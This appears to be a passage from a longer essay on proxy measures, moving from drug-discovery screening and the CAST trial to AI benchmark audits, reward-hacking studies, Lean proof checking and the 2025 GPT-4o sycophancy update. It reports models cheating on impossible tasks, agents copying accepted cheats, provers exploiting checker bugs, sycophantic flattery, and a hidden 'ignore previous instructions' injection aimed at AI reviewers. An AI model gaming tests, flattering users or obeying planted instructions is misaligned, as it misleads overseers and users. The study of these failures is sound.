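The law forces drug companies to collect an outside measure of quality. However well a new medicine does in test tubes and mice, the company has to test it in people before selling it. The industry therefore has decades of experience with proxies that a later result either confirms or overturns. Over the same decades, searching for candidates became far cheaper. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, give these figures:

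| Task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Making drug-like molecules | About 800 times as many per chemist per year, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| Reading DNA | Over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's shape from X-rays | At least 1,000 times fewer working hours than 50 years earlier |
| Testing a library of compounds on a protein | A tenfold fall in cost since the mid-1990s |

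Although screening became cheap, research spending per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Drugs that reached human trials were also more likely to fail than in the 1970s. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, named the trend "Eroom's law". "Eroom" is "Moore" spelt backwards, a reference to Moore's law of improving computer chips.

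Companies spent more and more on each new drug, but the number of new drugs didn't fall. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the US regulator, the FDA, approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010.

### A screen, a threshold and a later result

Scannell and Bosley try to explain the contrast with a model that uses the same bell curves as the earlier one for hiring by test score. Each candidate molecule has a score on a screen, $Y$, such as how tightly it binds to a protein involved in the disease, and a later result in people, $R$, which, unlike in the hiring model, is a pass or a fail. The correlation between $Y$ and $R$ is the screen's predictive validity.

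The company takes forward any candidate whose score reaches a threshold $y_t$. A candidate is good if its later result reaches another threshold, $r_t$. The share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}$$

Cheaper screening lets a company raise the first threshold. A company that wants one candidate and can afford to test 100 can set the threshold at the top 1%, about 2.33 standard deviations above average. If it can afford to test 1,000, it can raise the threshold to about 3.09 standard deviations.

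Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would work in people, and a company tests 10,000 for each one it takes forward. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that a screen with a validity (correlation with results in people) of 0.4 gives a success rate of 5%, and one with a validity of 0.5 gives 10%. To reach 10% with the weaker screen, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates. More generally, Scannell and Bosley find that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in validity can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates a company can screen.

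Rarity matters because bad candidates get so many chances to be lucky. Out of ten million candidates in this example, 10,000 are good and 9,990,000 are bad. The weaker screen picks 1,000, of which about 50 are good. A good candidate is therefore roughly 50 times as likely to get through as a bad one, and yet 19 out of 20 that get through are bad. The same model gives these success rates when the company takes the top ten-thousandth:

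| Good candidates in the pool | Success rate, validity 0.4 | Success rate, validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The same improvement to a screen at least doubles the success rate when good candidates are rare, but raises it by only about a quarter when they are common, because even a mediocre screen then does well. Scannell and Bosley therefore apply their results to the early stages of research and not to late trials, where a large share of the candidates may be good.

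Few people in a laboratory would notice a difference of 0.1 in correlation. Scannell and colleagues point out that it takes hundreds of samples to distinguish confidently even between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. Companies can rarely measure how well scores correlate with results in people, because they don't give people the candidates that scored badly.

Researchers can see only whether a candidate passes the next test, which is usually another proxy. A test-tube screen might predict results in mice very well but fail to predict results in people at all, and the project would look like a success for several years. Adding a second test can even lower the success rate if it largely repeats the first and has little connection with the final result.

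In this model, though, more screening never lowers the success rate, so cheap screening can't have raised the cost of drugs by itself. Something else must have got worse, or at least more expensive.

### Domagk's mice

Antibiotics are Scannell and colleagues' clearest example of falling validity. Around 1930 the German researcher Gerhard Domagk was testing dyes on bacteria in dishes and on infected mice. In 1932 he found one that had no effect in a dish but protected the mice, because the body turns it into an active form. Further work on it led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. Domagk had probably tested no more than several hundred dyes.

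By 1995 the industry had moved to testing large libraries of compounds against single proteins that bacteria need to survive. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth a human trial. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 such screens without finding a credible candidate.

In the model, the best of 200 compounds from a screen with a validity of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million from a screen with a validity of 0.2. Nobody measured either figure for the real screens, so this shows only that this account of the history is possible. There is a good biological reason to believe it, though, because a compound can bind tightly to a protein in a test tube and never get into a living bacterium, which has barriers to keep chemicals out and pumps to remove them. Domagk tested compounds in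 mice, so any drug that cured them had already got past both the barriers and the pumps.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the later companies. They wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and their libraries contained a lot of unsuitable chemicals. But companies had found plenty of these broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods much like Domagk's.

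A fast screen can also be valid. For years researchers could hardly grow the hepatitis C virus in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. Around 1999 a team created "replicons", shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Companies could then quickly screen compounds against replicons, which behaved enough like the virus for the screen to be valid, and the resulting drugs cure the infection.

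### Why poor models might stay in use

In drug research, a *disease model* is an animal, a cell culture or any other stand-in for a sick person. Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that good models fall out of use because they lead to effective drugs. Models of stomach-acid secretion, for instance, led to drugs that worked. Once the patents expired and cheap copies became available, companies had little reason to look for more. Models of Alzheimer's disease have not led to a cure, so researchers still use them because they have nothing better.

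The average validity can then fall without any model getting worse. If four diseases have models with validities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.5. Once researchers have found drugs for the first two diseases, the average for the remaining two is 0.35.

This is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test. In its favour, drugs that suppress stomach acid have very high success rates in trials and cancer drugs very low ones. But nobody knows the average validity of disease models in 1950 or in 2010. Scannell and Bosley complain that people who say the "low-hanging fruit" has gone often judge the height of the fruit by how hard research has become, which is circular. Their own account could go the same way if falling productivity were the main evidence of falling validity. (Scannell has also sold consulting services to firms that commercialise disease models, as the 2022 paper discloses.)

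Even a company that accepts the hypothesis may not want to pay for a better model, because once early trial results are public, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the model that found it. Scannell and Bosley also observe that managers can easily count the compounds screened and report the number to their superiors, but can at best make an educated guess about a model's validity. This is close to Christiano's worry that institutions pursue whatever they can measure.

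### Other reasons for the rising cost

In 2012 Scannell and his co-authors blamed several other things. He goes through them again in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, and still thinks they broadly explain the period up to 2010.

One is regulation. Since the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, each scandal has tended to add requirements that regulators rarely remove. Scannell now prefers not to blame regulators in particular, because the rules reflect what society expects, and few people would want to go back to the way doctors experimented on patients in 1950.

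Another is competition from old drugs, which he calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if everyone could listen to the Beatles for almost nothing and never tired of them. Cheap generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. This competition pushes companies towards diseases that no one has yet treated successfully.

The third is habit. Drug research was extremely profitable until about 2000, so companies got used to solving problems by adding money and people.

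Nobody has worked out how much of the 100-fold rise each cause accounts for, and the causes overlap. Generics are part of the reason good disease models fall out of use. Regulation may also have lowered the validity of early research. In an article for Drug Target Review, Scannell and Raminderpal Singh note that researchers found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Scannell says that "people are a pretty good model of people." Rules that protect people from untested compounds force companies to do more of the early search on proxies.

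Some of the extra money also paid for better checking. A modern trial costs more than collecting a doctor's impressions did in 1950, but its results are much more reliable. So the 100-fold figure can't be attributed to bad proxies alone.

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since then. Annual approvals have about doubled, partly because companies moved towards rare diseases with simple genetic causes, for which researchers can build better models. Scannell and colleagues report that projects supported by human genetic evidence are about twice as likely to succeed as those without it.

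Scannell thinks some early AI companies chose whichever biological tests were easiest to automate, and that feeding AI data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate ...". But he is enthusiastic about firms that start with realistic biology or human data and use AI to do more with it.

### Compulsory validation and the CAST trial

A drug that passes the laboratory stage normally goes through three phases of human trials. In the first, researchers mainly check safety. In the second, they look for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and in the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Third-phase researchers usually assign patients at random and hide who is taking what. They also usually state in advance which result will count as success, so a company can't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards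 without people noticing.

Scannell estimates that around 90% of projects fail in these trials, though nearly all had presumably looked good in animals and cells. By 2007, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animal studies of stroke. Researchers had tested 97 of them in people and had unequivocal evidence that two worked, aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug. They had given tirilazad, one of the failures, a median of 10 minutes after the stroke in animals and 5 hours after it in patients.

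Trials can also rely on proxies. Counting deaths may take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker result that stands in for the one patients care about. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they reasonably hoped this would save lives.

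The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope. Its researchers first gave heart-attack survivors a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it had worked to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

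The surrogate failed even though the original observation was correct. Patients with extra heartbeats did have a higher risk of death, probably because a badly damaged heart causes both. But this correlation across patients did not show that treatments that suppress more beats also save more lives, which is what matters when choosing a drug. Suppressing the beats did not repair the heart, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms.

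A small trial would probably have missed this. With 35 patients in each group, we would expect about three deaths on the drugs and one on placebo, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rentosertib

On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in China. The company describes the trial as the first in Phase 3 for a drug from generative AI. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually makes it harder to breathe. One of the company's AI systems chose a protein called TNIK as the target, and another generated a molecule to block it. According to the lead investigator, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

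Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on the earlier trial, which measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams a day had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo had lost 20.3. The new trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and follow them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines in that time. This is much closer to what patients want than how tightly a molecule binds TNIK, but it is still a proxy for living longer and feeling better.

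Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that the company also uses an AI system to predict how its trials will turn out. The real trial will check that prediction too, but the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well.

If rentosertib works, it will be a valuable drug and good evidence that AI can find one. But one working drug won't show that AI has raised the success rate, since ordinary methods also find drugs that work. One failure would be equally weak evidence that it hasn't. To find out, somebody would have to count how many AI-found candidates enter trials and how many fail.

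### From molecules to AI objectives

The arithmetic of rare candidates also applies to an AI system that searches millions of programs for the one that does what its user wants, provided that the evaluator's errors are ordinary noise. It matters less for a chatbot whose answers are mostly acceptable to begin with, because good candidates are common there, as in the top row of the table. The warning about chains of proxies applies too, since a language model whose output matches a second model's has passed the next test in the chain, which may be very little evidence of what the user wants.

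The drug model is too optimistic in one respect when applied to AI, because it leaves out rare candidates that reach the top of the ranking because of errors in the score. A fixed library of compounds doesn't adapt to the screen, but an optimiser that generates new candidates in response to the score will keep finding the score's errors. Programs that design molecules, such as Insilico's, are optimisers of this kind.

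A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether its early screen was any good, and it learns this only for the few candidates it took forward. An AI developer can often find out within days whether a program ran properly. The developer can also deliberately test some low-scoring outputs, and so could measure the screen's predictive validity directly, which drug researchers almost never can. This doesn't help with slow effects, such as what a news feed does to its readers over several years.

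Drug discovery and AI differ most in what happens after a proxy fails. When a mouse model misleads a drug company, the drug usually fails in an expensive trial and never goes on sale. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell wanted similar trials for algorithms, but most AI products still reach the public without one, so their users are the first to find out that the objective was wrong.

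## Whether checks on AI objectives keep pace with search

AI developers check their objectives, even though no regulator requires them to run a trial first. They test models before release, outsiders audit the tests, and mathematicians have software that checks proofs. According to step 5 of the argument about unchecked objectives, this work will fall behind as search improves. The years 2025 and 2026 are a good test of that prediction, because scores rose very quickly and several groups re-examined what the scores had measured.

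### Code that passes and code that people accept

Programmers who work on shared software submit their changes as *pull requests*. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads each one and decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for AI coding, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It checks the AI's solutions with automated tests, which are quicker than a maintainer's review.

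METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, studied how well SWE-bench's tests predict whether a maintainer would accept a change. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it paid four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

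Even with that allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The automated score was on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' score. Some objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the comments and try again, so this result isn't a limit on what the agents could do.

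The trend matters more for step 5 than the gap, but the evidence for the trend is thin. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap seemed to narrow. The faults may also have become milder. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many problems where the older model failed the tests, the newer one's only fault was untidy code. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

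### A benchmark that was 30% broken

OpenAI also examined SWE-bench Verified, concluded that it no longer gave a useful signal, and advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The top pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

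An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 of them, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. Some tests rejected correct code because it didn't match details the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks had no known fault. A model with that pass rate must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved all 482 others. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in roughly 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as a hidden requirement. A model might meet a hidden requirement by studying the surrounding code, by luck, or because it had seen the original solution in training.

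OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The scores had climbed most of the way to the top before the audit, as step 5 predicts. But the delay was months, not years, and the company published the result even though it made its own models' scores less impressive.

### Whether newer models cheat more

A flawed test does less harm if nobody exploits the flaw. Anthropic has given several of its models coding tasks that have no honest solution, and counted how often each model cheated to pass the tests. It then repeated this with an instruction not to cheat. A blog post called *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the figures. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes on its tests of a new model.)

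| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Told not to cheat | 25.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |

The cheating rate hardly changed from model to model without the instruction, but with it Opus 4.7 cheated a third as often as Opus 4.6. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model, so a difference of a few points is probably due to chance.

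Telling a model not to cheat can also increase cheating. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of Anthropic's results, covers impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% of them normally and 31.6% when told not to. Mythos Preview, a more capable model, cheated on 13.3% normally and 3.8% when told not to.

Comparisons across developers show mixed trends. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared models on five sets of agent tasks, using only tasks that every model in a given comparison had apparently passed. Reward hacking generally became more common with each release, up to GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The paper treats this as a description of the period rather than a property of the models, because the rate also depends on which loopholes each task leaves open.

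*SpecBench* (2026) shows the opposite trend. Coding agents could see one set of tests, while the researchers kept another set hidden. Nearly every model did well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, though even the strongest scored somewhat lower.

The two results are compatible. A weak programmer can fit her code to the examples in front of her and fail on the rest without intending to cheat, and the SpecBench gap includes failures of this kind. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, but they may find more loopholes, because finding one takes some skill.

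Training seems to matter as well as skill. On the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, compares this with 0.6% for the sibling model DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. One pair of models is only suggestive evidence, but it fits the idea that training on a score teaches a model to look for any way to raise that score.

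Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on that benchmark but cheated on 45% of Anthropic's impossible tasks, so pooling the two rates would be uninformative. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

Agents often cheat even when they know what the user wants. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, and judges counted 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.

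These results don't support a general law. The Opus 4.7 figure suggests that developers can reduce cheating in particular settings, but on tasks with no honest solution, five successive models cheated about 40% of the time unless someone told them not to.

### Cheating that spreads

Most of these tests give a task to a single agent, but companies now often run agents in teams that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such teams in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

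Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was wrong. Correct code failed that test, just as correct addition would fail a test that required 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and worked without the sentence.

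From the second round on, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example raised the older GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

A correct verdict on the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the record nearly always marked as rejected.

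Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited the label as their reason. The record also gave agents a cheat that was working code and passed the faulty test, which every honest program failed. The second would account for agents copying cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. In a smaller team experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record,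 and 82% of agents still cheated.

It is less clear how far the habit lasts. Agents that had come across an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on the next one, in the same conversation, 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. On the second problem in the large networks, where nobody had labelled any code as accepted, all 3,055 agents kept to the rule.

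These conditions favoured cheating, since every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the result adds to step 5 by showing that a single fault in an evaluator can affect many agents at once, because each accepted cheat becomes an example for any agent that reads it, and improving the evaluator afterwards doesn't erase the example.

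### Models as checkers

Better models can also do more of the checking. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had AI agents run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249, and the two reviews largely agreed on what was wrong. OpenAI says such flaws are easier to find now than they would have been a short time ago. This is direct evidence for Shulman's point that people can use better AI to improve their own checks.

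The agents were weakest at identifying tests that check too little, which is the fault that matters most here. They flagged it in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers flagged it in 9.4%. Such tests are easy to miss because they produce a pass, which nobody complains about, whereas people notice an overly strict test when good code fails it. Models also seem better at finding faults in an existing test than at writing a new one, since METR found that none of the tests its models designed were useful.

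A model that grades work can also be a target. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports on a biomechanics paper that contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The instruction was hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper after the sleuth Nick Brown found the text. AlphaEvolve's "critical system override" was much the same trick. Adding more AI reviewers would not help if they all obeyed the hidden instruction.

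### What a proof checker checks

Mathematics has the best evaluator. People or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The kernel isn't a neural network, and persuasive wording doesn't affect its result.

This kind of checking has sped up as much as search has. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, he released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional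 proof. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Nobody will ever read those 17 million lines, and nobody needs to. Somebody does need to read the statement. The kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to validate that the statement says what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

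$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right, but it is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That mistake is harmless, since any attempt to prove a false statement would fail. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone writes two conditions that can never both hold, anything follows from them, and the kernel will correctly accept a meaningless proof.

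Such mistakes are common in the collections of problems that researchers use to train and compare AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. They got 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample. (The versions overlap, so these counts aren't an error rate.) Some faults come from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts 3 from 2 in the natural numbers the answer is 0, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0. Others were in the original problem. One asks for a proof that the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy

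$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n, \quad \text{where } u = y - 2x$$

but its author had swapped $x$ and $u$. With $n = 1$ the formula gives $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. No improvement in the Lean code could repair that.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model is the largest trial of this system so far. About 45% came with Lean code. Within a day the company withdrew three papers over a sign error and revised 14 more. The error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*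 (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

The Lean code that comes with a paper may not state the paper's main result. Xena counts around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" would have been misled.

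A related mismatch turned up in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two contain different arguments. In one place the paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean theorem uses five. They use a toy example to show how this can happen. A user asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The user's proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the valid Lean proof it returned did not verify the user's argument.

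The mismatch does not cast doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem itself. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the paper why the theorem is true, because Lean does not guarantee that the paper's argument works, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it is true.

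Even experts can disagree about the statement being proved. OpenAI left its proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists with a committee of five physicists. After the committee released the Lean code, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the million-dollar prize problem explicitly excludes. His post is polemical, but he objects to the theorem's statement, and no proof checker could settle that objection.

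The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bug that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The developers have since patched it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an older bug, which let one command report success without a properly checked proof. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole. The main defence is to run a proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to all share the same bug.

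Mathematics is still well ahead of other fields, because validation there usually takes much less work than proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes one sentence to state. Validation can be a large job, though, when the concepts are new to Lean. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library written by AI, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. But once people have checked a definition, everyone can reuse it. Lean's main library, mathlib, holds over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Such reuse is an exception to step 3 of the argument, which held that people have to repeat validation for each use.

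### Who does the checking

Investors will pay for verification. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. Its agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked Lean code.

Validation takes more human time and is harder to sell. METR had to hire people with inside knowledge of the three software projects. Having five engineers review each of a benchmark's 286 tasks takes 1,430 reviews, and the owner's competitors could then use the benchmark for free. Much of the work of validating the 722 papers fell to outsiders. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, Infobae reports, and OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects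 most to be correct or fixable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. The Xena post notes that anyone could run the missing checks on the Lean code, but that nobody had done so systematically by mid-November.

Step 5 describes the imbalance between the three hours of computing needed to produce a paper and the days an expert needs to read it. This imbalance arises even where OpenAI has no wish to mislead anyone, because the company can easily produce another paper and the work of reading it falls to someone else.

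### The update that users liked

A company that has the resources to run checks may still check the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

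The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model then went through the usual checks. It did well on the automated evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody singled out sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for the model discourage it.

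OpenAI released the new version because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind. OpenAI's account only touches on this problem. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, both the reward and the test favour flattery. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell's proposed trials for algorithms would have avoided this by measuring something the company had not optimised. The expert testers, who were the only check in the process that didn't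 depend on a score, were the ones who noticed something.

Garfinkel expected commercial pressure to correct bad objectives, and in this case it did, within days. But the sycophancy in April 2025 was blatant, and ChatGPT had very many users to complain about it. A milder version might have kept the good ratings and drawn few complaints. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

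OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try some models on volunteers first. Other developers now measure the problem too. In May 2026 Willison quoted results from an automatic classifier that Anthropic had run on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Such measurements let a developer detect the problem without waiting for users to complain. The classifier measures whether Claude speaks frankly and disagrees when it should, but Anthropic would have to ask people some months later to find out whether the advice helped them.
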